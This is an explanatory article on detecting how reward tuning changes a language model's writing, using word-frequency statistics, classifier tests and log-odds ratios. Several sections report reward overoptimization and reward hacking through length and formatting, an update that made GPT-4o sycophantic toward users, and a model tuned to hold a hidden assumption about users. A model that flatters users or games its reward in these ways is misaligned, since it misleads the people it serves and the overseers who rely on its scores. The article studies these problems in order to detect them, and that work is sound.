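# Word Statistics and Clustering as Ways to Describe How Tuning Changes a Language Model's Outputs

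## What is compared: a model's outputs before and after tuning

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and then tune it to answer questions, follow instructions and respond in a certain manner. Much of this tuning uses rewards. A scoring rule rates the model's responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers intend some of the resulting changes in the model's writing, but others may come from flaws in the scoring rule, such as a tendency to give long answers high scores regardless of their content.

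Researchers can find out what tuning changed by comparing a model's outputs from before and after. Using ordinary text statistics, which take little computation, they can tally which words became more common, count bullet points or emoji, and sort the texts into topics or clusters. A newer method, which takes more computation, is to give both sets of texts to another language model and ask it what differs. All of these methods examine only the texts, so connecting any difference to the reward requires further argument.

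### Policies and reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, and a *policy* is the rule by which the system picks an action. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. The policy is then the model itself, which gives each prompt *x* a probability distribution π(*y* | *x*) over responses *y*. The same prompt can produce different responses, so comparing two models means using samples of their responses to compare two distributions.

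The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe for tuning. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on questions with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled with the one people preferred, and use them to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score *r*. Training fits the scores to the labels by modelling the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 as σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that scores two points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. In the last step, an algorithm samples responses from the model being tuned, called the policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy to make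 high-scoring responses more likely.

Most implementations also penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. They maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(*y* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y* | *x*) over the policy's own responses, where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the labelled pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so a flaw in the labels directly affects the policy.

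A model asked what regular exercise is good for could name better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a single sentence, or give the same benefits as a numbered list. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs like this by rewriting a response to exaggerate a single feature. The preference models they tested chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. If a reward model scores the list slightly higher on every prompt, tuning makes lists more likely on every prompt, including those where prose would be better.

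In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced formatting bias from the training data to the tuned policy. When list-favouring pairs made up 0.7% of the reward model's training data, its preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Policies tuned against reward models with such biases used more lists and bold text, and the increase was largest when the algorithm kept sampling new responses during training.

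### Overoptimization

*Overoptimization* is tuning a model so far against a reward model that the reward score keeps rising while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses, then tuned a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

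The gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under reinforcement learning follows R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α sets the early gain, and β sets the rate at which exploitation of the proxy reduces it. The curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), but the proxy score does not indicate where this peak occurs.

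Four years later the problem is still there. Lambert, in the November 2026 edition, calls it unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, DPO and methods that only pick the best of several responses. The survey also reports that models most often exploit a reward through writing style, especially length, so simple text statistics may help detect it.

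In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) estimate how much tuning is useful. The gain in real reward grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Past K ≈ log M, further tuning gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3.

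A reward model's accuracy on existing text is also a poor guide to what a policy trained against it will write. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies using language models as the reward. Reward models that reasoned before their verdict agreed more often with a larger reference model on a fixed set of stories than those that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the reasoning reward models produced policies with a lower peak rating from the reference model. In one run with a reasoning reward model, the policy's rating reached 803 Elo points (the scale used for chess players) and then dropped to 501. The reference is also a learned model, so these ratings are not human opinion.

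### Why a description, and not only a score

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) justify comparing outputs by arguing that standard evaluations miss any change their designers did not anticipate.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. Offline evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but no evaluation before release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including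 a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Systematically comparing old and new responses could reveal a change that existing metrics miss, and would provide evidence that is harder to overrule than testers' impressions.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) compares a legal reasoning model's outputs before and after tuning. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 0.43. The tuned model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers also grew by 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon. Simple counts would detect these changes in style but not the drop in accuracy, which was found only because the examples had known answers. Open-ended chat has no such answers to check against, so a change in style may be the only visible sign of a problem.

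### Paired outputs

A comparison uses *paired outputs*, which are both models' responses to the same prompts. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and set aside another 500 to check their findings.

Both models need the same sampling settings, most obviously the same temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that lowering the temperature changes a model's average result as well as the noise around it, so even a single model would give different results at two temperatures. A cap on response length also matters, because it cuts off more of the wordier model's text and so hides part of a difference that a researcher may be looking for.

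Pairing by prompt removes a large source of noise. Wang's illustration is a pair of exams: if A scores 50% this year and B scored 60% last year, last year's questions may simply have been easier, whereas on one and the same exam the ten-point gap means more. For a feature such as lists, let A(*x*) be 1 if the first model's response to prompt *x* contains a list and 0 if not, and define B(*x*) likewise for the second model. Then

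Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Both models tend to use a list when asked for a recipe but not when greeted. The covariance between their results is therefore large, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each prompt cancels most of the variation that comes from the prompts.

The remaining variation is mostly between answers to the same prompt, and averaging several responses per prompt reduces it. Wang calculates the gain for a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. An unpaired comparison can detect differences of about 11 percentage points, a paired one can detect about 8, and a paired one with averaging can detect 2 to 4. The same arithmetic applies to the share of responses that contain a list.

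Both models should also get the same prompts so that differences in topic don't hide the effect of tuning. If one model answered questions about cooking and the other answered questions about tax law, the differences in their word counts would mostly reflect the subject matter.

### Which model counts as "before"

Many authors use the term *base model* only for a model that has been pretrained and not yet tuned. Others, including Zhang and colleagues, use it for whatever model the tuning under study started from. The wider sense suits comparisons better, as long as the writer states when the base model is purely pretrained, because how to interpret the difference in outputs depends on the starting model.

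Comparing a tuned model with a purely pretrained one shows the effect of everything that came after pretraining. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of what looks like an online almanac. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full tuning, answers in two tidy sentences. Word statistics on such a pair would mostly reflect the fact that one model behaves like an assistant and the other does not, and this difference could easily hide a quirk of the reward model.

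An instruction-tuned base model already answers questions, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Gao and colleagues started their policies from an instruction-tuned model, and Lambert notes that the reference model in the KL penalty is usually instruction-tuned too. But Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-it, the instruction-tuned model in their first experiment, already strongly favoured lists and bold text before they tuned it. For later experiments they switched to a version that favoured them much less. If a model already puts lists in most of its answers, even a badly biased reward can add few more, so a small measured difference would be weak evidence about how biased the reward is.

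Researchers can compare a tuned model with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through the same run. Both have the same prompts, reward and algorithm, and only the amount of tuning differs. This is the natural choice for studying overoptimization, which began early in *Better Call Reward*. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on a small held-out set fell from 0.500 to 0.333. Raychev and colleagues saved sample outputs every ten steps, so a researcher could compare the model at its peak with the final model. Comparing the final model with the model at step zero would mix the useful part of tuning with the harmful part.

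Outsiders often have none of these and must compare two public releases. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The change is real, but a release can combine many adjustments, as OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o did, and the outputs do not show which one caused the change.

### Three questions

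With enough samples, a statistical test will nearly always show that a model's outputs differ after any serious tuning. A description of how they differ can be true and still miss what the tuning was meant to change. Kempf and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemma model that had been tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They correctly found that its answers were shorter and less detailed, but this was a side effect of the tuning. The assumption about gender hardly ever showed in responses to the WildChat prompts, so methods that examine only those responses had little evidence of it to find.

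Showing that the reward caused a difference requires another kind of evidence, ideally from changing the reward and tuning again. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned one small model several times with a reward that subtracted λ points per hundred tokens, for λ = 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but also made them overconfident and, on open-ended factual questions, less accurate. At λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at the base model's level, so the shift came from the penalty and not from reinforcement learning itself. Comparing only the base model and the λ = 8 model could not have shown which of the two was responsible.

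Even a difference that the reward caused may be harmless. On the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built, reward models' choices differed from the human majority's only around 15% of the time for structured answers, compared with more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness. An increase in bullet points after tuning may therefore reflect what people prefer.

### The tools, and what makes a method a baseline

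A *bag of words* reduces a text to its word counts and discards the order. An *embedding* is a vector that a neural network computes for a text, so that similar texts have nearby vectors. A *describer* is a language model that reads samples from both models and states how they differ, for instance that one gives more warnings. A *judge* is a language model that checks whether such a statement holds for a given response or pair of responses.

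A baseline is a simple method that a more elaborate one has to beat. Word ratios, style counts, topic models and clusters of embeddings qualify because they need little computation, give the same result every time for the same texts and settings, and do not use a language model to judge the texts. These methods can be very simple. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four biases by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. Embeddings are a borderline case because the network's training determines which texts come out as similar, and a researcher cannot inspect that the way one inspects a word count. They still qualify because the network is not used to judge what changed.

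## Testing whether the two sets of outputs can be told apart

Before describing how tuning changed a model's outputs, a researcher can check whether they changed at all. One way is to train a classifier, a program that assigns labels to texts, to predict whether the original or the tuned model wrote a response. If it labels new responses correctly more often than chance, the models write differently. Its accuracy measures their *separability*, from 50% if it cannot distinguish the models to 100% if it never confuses them.

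### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test assesses whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a version that uses a classifier. To apply it to tuning, a researcher labels the base model's responses 0 and the tuned model's responses 1, then randomly splits them into a training set and a test set. The researcher trains a classifier on the training set, measures its accuracy on the test set, and computes a p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least that high if both models' responses came from the same distribution.

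The p-value is easy to compute. If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can beat guessing, so the number of correct answers on *n* held-out responses follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. The accuracy is then roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4*n*). For 1,000 responses the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and any accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

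This calculation assumes that the held-out responses are independent, but two responses to the same prompt are not. The error makes the test conservative. A classifier that attributes everything about cheese to the tuned model will get one response to a cheese prompt right and the other wrong, so if the models are identical, its accuracy varies less than the formula predicts.

Small samples are a bigger problem. If a classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a 94% chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 held-out responses, but only 41% with 200. Holding out more responses leaves fewer for training, which makes the classifier worse. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this as a reason not to use the test on small data sets. An accuracy near 50% may therefore mean that the models are alike, or only that the classifier was too weak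 or the sample too small.

### Why the split must be by prompt

With paired outputs, the random division in the second step should keep all responses to a prompt on the same side. Otherwise the classifier can learn about the test prompts during training, which can bias its accuracy in either direction.

Suppose each model answers each prompt once. If the base model's answer about Brie is in the training part and the tuned model's answer is in the test part, a classifier that has learned to associate Brie with the base model will get the test answer wrong. Across many prompts, this can push the accuracy below 50%. If each model instead answers each prompt ten times, and one usually suggests Camembert as a substitute while the other suggests goat cheese, the classifier can memorize these preferences and recognize them in the test part. The difference is real, but the accuracy overstates how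 well the classifier would do on new prompts, where it can rely only on the models' general habits.

A useful check is to sample the base model twice and run the whole procedure on the two sets. The accuracy should be close to 50%, and a clearly different result points to a mistake in the sampling or the split.

*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) develops a classifier test that can be used when the two models received different prompts. The test corrects for the mismatch using an estimated density ratio.

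### How separable language models are

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of mostly synthetic dialogues. They used 10,000 of each model's responses for training and 1,000 for testing, with the same split for every model. Their classifier was LLM2vec, a language model adapted to compute embeddings, with an added layer that scores each of the five models as the possible source. They fine-tuned it on the first 512 tokens of each response.

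The classifier correctly identified which model wrote 97.1% of the held-out responses, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%. Accuracy was 96.3% for four smaller instruction-tuned models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and 87.3% for their purely pretrained counterparts, compared with 25% for guessing. A classifier trained on the instruction-tuned models' UltraChat responses also generalized to other kinds of prompt, reaching 92.4% on their responses to WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Kempf and colleagues used.

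The result closest to a before-and-after comparison is for Qwen2.5-7B, where a classifier told the purely pretrained version from the instruction-tuned one with 96.8% accuracy. But Sun and colleagues do not say which prompts they used. Elsewhere in the study, pretrained models continued web text, with some randomness and a penalty on repetition, while instruction-tuned models answered UltraChat prompts and always chose the most likely token. If the same was true here, the classifier could have succeeded partly by telling web pages from dialogues. The randomness probably mattered less, because when they compared sampling methods on a single Llama model, the classifier's best accuracy for any pair was 59.6%.

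Two other experiments in the study show more directly that tuning creates these differences. Fine-tuning pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues cut a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%. Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained Qwen model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy, even though they differed only in their tuning data.

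### Which parts of the text carry the signal

Sun and colleagues altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version to find out what makes it possible to tell the models apart. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| What the classifier receives | Five chat models | Four instruction-tuned models | Four pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
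| Words only, without special characters | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same words, shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| The same letters, shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Markdown formatting only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Chinese translation | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| *Guessing* | *20* | *25* | *25* |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and the order of ideas and leaves only word counts, but the classifier still identified 88.9% of the chat models' responses. Even very common words differ in frequency. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other chat models. Shuffling the letters also destroys the words, which removes most of the signal.

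For the markdown test, Sun and colleagues kept the marks for bold and italic text, headers, lists and code blocks, and replaced all other text with "xxx". Accuracy using these marks alone was 73.1% for the chat models and 38.5% for the pretrained models. Sun and colleagues describe the lower figure as near chance, since pretrained models mostly write plain text. But with 1,000 test responses per model, 38.5% is far too high to be luck, so even these models differ a little in their formatting.

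The beginning of a response is especially useful for telling models apart. Classifiers given only the first token identified about half of the responses from chat and instruction-tuned models, because these models tend to start differently. ChatGPT often opens with "Certainly", while Claude tends to refer back to the prompt with phrases such as "According to the text" or "Based on the text". The first words of pretrained models overlap much more, and "the", "and" and "of" are among the most frequent for all four.

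A classifier can do well using words alone and fairly well using formatting alone, because the same response usually contains several clues to which model wrote it. The accuracies therefore are not shares of a total, and removing one clue lowers accuracy only slightly. When Sun and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models to write plain text without lists or bold, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%.

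### Turning a classifier into a list of phrases

A fine-tuned network does not directly show which features it relies on. A researcher can read the responses it classifies most confidently, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest, or replace it with a simpler classifier whose weights can be inspected. Sun and colleagues took the second approach, using logistic regression on TF-IDF features.

TF-IDF stands for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". The method starts by counting every word and every pair of adjacent words in each response. It then gives more weight to terms that occur in few responses. In the default version that scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* describes (scikit-learn is a widely used machine learning library), the weight of a term *t* is

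idf(*t*) = log((1 + *n*)/(1 + df(*t*))) + 1,

where *n* is the number of responses and df(*t*) is the number that contain the term. Take 20,000 responses, all containing "the" and 1,000 containing "certainly". The weight of "the" is 1 and the weight of "certainly" is about 4, so one "certainly" counts as much as four uses of "the". Finally, the method divides each response's vector of weighted counts by its length, so that long and short responses have vectors of the same size. This last step hides most of any change in how long the responses are, which the researcher has to measure separately.

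Logistic regression then assigns each term *j* a coefficient *w*ⱼ. For a response with TF-IDF values *v*ⱼ, the estimated probability that the tuned model wrote it is

σ(*b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …),

where *b* is a constant and σ is the same function that turns reward differences into preferences. Training chooses the coefficients that make the true labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large values. Terms with large positive coefficients are evidence for the tuned model, and terms with large negative ones are evidence for the base model. With more than two models, each gets its own set of coefficients.

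This simple classifier reached 85.5% on the five chat models, compared with 95.1% for the fine-tuned network on text without special characters. Sorting its coefficients produced a list of characteristic phrases for each model. ChatGPT's list included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and Claude's included "here", "according to" and "based on". Deleting common words such as "the" and "and", as many text-analysis programs do first, would be a mistake here because these words can help to classify writing style, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

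The ranking is less reliable than it looks, because a coefficient measures what a term adds once the model has accounted for all the others. "According" and "according to" nearly always occur together, so the regression has little basis for dividing the credit between them. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows this by predicting wages from age and experience, which rise together. On some subsets of the data, age had a positive coefficient and experience a negative one, and on others the signs were reversed. A penalty on large coefficients spread the weight across both, so each coefficient was small. Another kind of penalty, which sets some coefficients to zero, dropped one of the two, and which correlated feature it drops can change from subset to subset.

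If a tuned model opens every answer with "Certainly! Here is", the regression may split the weight among "certainly", "certainly here" and "here is", and each could rank below a less important phrase whose weight isn't split. A phrase missing from the list may therefore still have become much more common. Refitting the regression on different sets of prompts shows which coefficients are stable. Comparing each term's frequency in the two sets separately, as log-odds ratios do, avoids splitting the weight.

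### Asking a language model what differs

Sun and colleagues also had a language model, ChatGPT, describe how responses differ. They gave it two responses to the same prompt, without saying which model wrote which, and asked for five bullet points on how each differed in tone, word choice, opening lines, formatting and content. They repeated this for 35 pairs and had ChatGPT condense the results into one summary per model. The summaries describe ChatGPT's own responses as detailed and heavily formatted, and Claude's as concise and plain.

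When Claude, Grok and Gemini took over as describers, they gave similar accounts of detail and formatting but agreed less about tone. Claude called ChatGPT's tone authoritative and formal, whereas Grok called it warm and inviting. Sun and colleagues did not check the descriptions against new responses, so the study cannot settle such disagreements. The prompt also named the five aspects to compare, so other differences were less likely to appear in the descriptions.

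### What survives a paraphrase

To test whether the chat models differ only in word choice, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase their responses. A new classifier still told the models apart with 91.4% accuracy. They conclude that meaning plays a larger part than exact wording in distinguishing them.

The paraphrases are weak evidence for this, because Sun and colleagues report that paraphrasing left the formatting largely unchanged, including the number of numbered lists, and formatting alone gave 73.1% accuracy. The Chinese translations replaced nearly all of the English words but may also have kept the layout. The summaries are better evidence, because condensing a response into one paragraph removes its layout and much of its wording, and accuracy was still 58.1%, nearly three times the rate for guessing. Some of the difference must therefore be in what the responses say or how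 much detail they give.

Methods that use only words can detect a difference more easily than they can describe it. A bag-of-words classifier can identify which set most responses came from, partly because differences in content also change which words appear. But a list of overused phrases may not reveal the underlying change. A model that has learned to cover every side of a question might use "additionally" and "overall" more often, but its answers would still cover every side if a researcher deleted those words.

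### What high accuracy does not show

A classifier can tell two sets of outputs apart using one reliable clue, and its accuracy would be the same whether that clue was a contraction such as "don't" or a dangerous piece of advice. If tuning made a model begin every answer with "Certainly!" and changed nothing else, a classifier could reach almost 100% accuracy. Real differences can be nearly as simple. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave six models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the same essay prompts on topics such as climate and maths anxiety. The models' contraction rates ranged from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words. In a 300-word answer, that is an average of about 0.4 contractions for the lowest model and 9 for the highest. If contractions were spread evenly across answers, a rule that looked for three or more would tell these two models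 apart over 99% of the time.

Even very light tuning can change a model's outputs detectably. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a test that doesn't need a classifier. It counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token, then compares the matches within each model's set with the matches between the sets. Repeatedly shuffling the responses between the sets shows how often a difference as large arises by chance, which gives a p-value. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate. After a single pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. A positive result after full-scale tuning is therefore weak evidence that the tuning went wrong.

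Low accuracy can also be misleading, because a rare but serious change barely raises it. The best accuracy any classifier can achieve is (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of responses. If tuning makes a model give harmful advice in 1% of its answers and leaves the rest unchanged, *d* is at most 0.01 and no classifier can exceed 50.5%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test would need about 62,000 held-out responses to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over chance this small.

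## Overused words and phrases: log-odds ratios

A tuned model may write "underscore" thirty times as often as its base model, and a list of such words is the most direct description of how its writing has changed. The list depends heavily on the method used to compare word counts. Some methods fill it with common words like "the" and "of", and others with words that happened to appear in a few responses.

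### From counts to a log-odds ratio

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) tries a series of measures on Democrats' and Republicans' speeches about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. Readers know the debate well enough to tell whether a list of each party's words makes sense.

A word's rate is its count divided by the total number of words. Subtracting one party's rate from the other's put "to", "the", "and" and "of" near the top of the lists, because the rates of common words can differ by larger amounts. If "the" rises from 6.0% of all words to 6.1%, it gains 1,000 uses per million words. A rare word that becomes a hundred times as common, from 0.5 uses per million to 50, gains about 50.

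Dividing the rates removes this advantage. The ratio usually uses odds instead of rates. A word with rate *f* has odds *f*/(1 − *f*), which is almost equal to *f* for all but the most common words. The *log-odds ratio* is the natural logarithm of the word's odds in one set of texts divided by its odds in the other. It is zero when the word is equally common in both, about +2.3 when it is ten times as common in the first set, and about −2.3 when it is ten times as common in the second.

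Ratios have the opposite weakness of favouring rare words. The odds of a Republican senator using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but for "April" they were 7.4 times as high. A word that only one side used has an infinite ratio. Statisticians often avoid this by adding a small number, such as 0.5, to every count. Even so, three uses by a tuned model and none by the base model would make a word look seven times as common (3.5 divided by 0.5). With this kind of smoothing, "bankruptcy" and "Chinese" still took top places in the Senate lists. Requiring a minimum count does not help much either, since the words just above the minimum then take the top places.

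### The variance, the z-score and the prior

The plain log-odds ratio includes no measure of its uncertainty. If a word appears *y*_T times in the tuned model's outputs and *y*_B times in the base model's, the variance of its log-odds ratio is approximately 1/*y*_T + 1/*y*_B, which depends mostly on the smaller count. If the base model used a word only once, the variance is at least 1, however often the tuned model used it. Monroe and colleagues therefore rank words by a z-score, which is the log-odds ratio divided by its standard error (the square root of the variance).

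The z-scores showed the real division in the debate, with Republicans talking about the baby and the medical procedure, and Democrats about women and their right to choose. But "the", "of", "be" and "not" still ranked too high. Each side used such words tens of thousands of times, which makes the standard error tiny, so even a trivial difference gets a large z-score. Monroe and colleagues advise against deleting these words beforehand, because a standard deletion list would have removed "her" from a debate about abortion.

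Their remedy is an *informative Dirichlet prior*. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of word rates. Using one as a prior works like adding the same imaginary text to both sides before comparing them. The researcher chooses the length of this text, α₀ words, and fills it with words in the proportions of some large reference collection. A word that makes up a share *p* of the reference collection gets α = α₀*p* imaginary uses on each side. With *n*_T and *n*_B for the total numbers of words, the estimate becomes

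δ = log[(*y*_T + α)/(*n*_T + α₀ − *y*_T − α)] − log[(*y*_B + α)/(*n*_B + α₀ − *y*_B − α)],

its variance is approximately

σ² = 1/(*y*_T + α) + 1/(*y*_B + α),

and the z-score is δ/σ.

The prior adds the same number of imaginary uses of a word to both sides, which pulls every word towards "no difference", and real uses have to outweigh that pull. A rare word has so few real uses that even a small α can outweigh them. A very common word has many real uses, but its α is also large. Scaling α this way is the advantage over adding 0.5 to every count, which gives "the" and an obscure technical term the same number of imaginary uses.

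Monroe and colleagues based the prior's word proportions on Senate speeches on all topics and set its size to 500 words per party per day. With this prior, "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the Republican top twenty.

Another option is a Laplace prior, which sets the estimated difference in usage to exactly zero for most words. It takes much more computation but produces a short list, which helps a researcher who wants to know which words matter and not just how they rank.

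### A worked example: Llama before and after tuning

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.2-3B Base, which is only pretrained, with Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, which Meta also tuned to follow instructions and match human preferences. They gave both models the first half of 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and had them continue each one. The abstracts were all from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. A program then labelled each word's part of speech and reduced it to its dictionary form, so that "underscore" and "underscores" counted together. Juzek and Ward took the words that Instruct used significantly more often than Base and ranked them by percentage increase.

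"Nuanced" ranked first, with an increase of 8,343%. "Firstly", "reliance", "generalizability" and "underscore" were also near the top. But the top fourteen also included "radar", "flake" and "theanine" (an amino acid found in tea), which are not usually associated with chatbots.

Base's published rates are all multiples of about 0.61 uses per million words, which suggests that 0.61 per million is a single use. If so, Base used "nuanced" once, "firstly" 4 times and "underscore" 7 times. These inferred counts reproduce the published percentages almost exactly, but they imply totals of about 1.64 million words for Base and 1.77 million for Instruct, less than the 2.3 and 2.2 million that Juzek and Ward give.

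"Nuanced", with 91 uses against 1, has a log-odds ratio of 4.4 and a standard error of √(1/91 + 1/1), or about 1.0, so its z-score is 4.4. "Underscore", with 221 uses against 7, has a lower log-odds ratio of 3.4, but its standard error is only 0.38, so its z-score is higher, at 8.8. The table gives the same calculation for other words, in the order of the published ranking. Its last two columns add a prior whose word proportions are those of both models' combined outputs.

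| Word | Uses by Instruct | Uses by Base | Increase | Log-odds ratio | z, no prior | z, prior of 100,000 words | z, prior of 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 91 | 1 | 8,343% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| firstly | 211 | 4 | 4,794% | 3.9 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 5.2 |
| underscore | 221 | 7 | 2,829% | 3.4 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| radar | 29 | 1 | 2,591% | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| theanine | 19 | 1 | 1,663% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
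| secondly | 183 | 10 | 1,598% | 2.8 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 4.5 |

Even without a prior, the order changes completely. "Underscore" moves above "nuanced", and "secondly", which was one place below "theanine" in the published list, moves far above it. "Secondly" and "theanine" have almost the same ratio, but the ratio for "secondly" is based on 193 uses and the ratio for "theanine" on 20.

The smaller prior adds 2.7 imaginary uses of "nuanced" to each side, so Base's single use becomes 3.7. This lowers the log-odds ratio from 4.4 to 3.2, but it lowers the standard error proportionally more, from 1.0 to 0.53, so the z-score rises. The z-score of "theanine" also rises slightly. A weak prior therefore leaves accidental words on the list, but well below the words with more evidence.

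The larger prior is about three times as long as both models' outputs combined. It lowers the z-scores of "radar" and "theanine" below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, while those of "firstly" and "underscore" stay above 5. It also moves the z-scores of common words closer to zero. If Instruct used "the" for 6.0% of its words and Base for 6.1%, the z-score would be about −4.0 without a prior, further from zero than that of "theanine". With the larger prior, it would be −1.5.

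No single length for the prior is correct, so a researcher should report the length chosen and check which words stay on the list when it changes. Outside text is a better source of the prior's word proportions than the outputs, because a prior built from the outputs uses the same data twice. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own prior, but nearly all of its text came from speeches on other topics.

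The list ranks "nuance" second, as a verb. The labelling program probably mislabelled some uses of "nuanced" as a verb, since "multifaceted" appears lower down as the non-existent verb "multifacete". Combining the entries for "nuance" and "nuanced" gives 160 uses against 2 and raises the z-score without a prior from 4.4 to 6.1. The list also has no word with an infinite increase, so Juzek and Ward must have either dropped the words that Base never used or counted them as used once. Dropping them would be a serious loss in a study of tuning, because researchers would want to see words that are entirely new to the model. A prior allows such words to stay in the ranking.

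### Words that come in clumps

The z-score and the chi-square test that Juzek and Ward used both treat every word as an independent draw, but the words in a real text are not independent. If a word like "theanine" appears once in a text, it will probably appear again, so nineteen uses in one continuation are closer to one piece of evidence than to nineteen.

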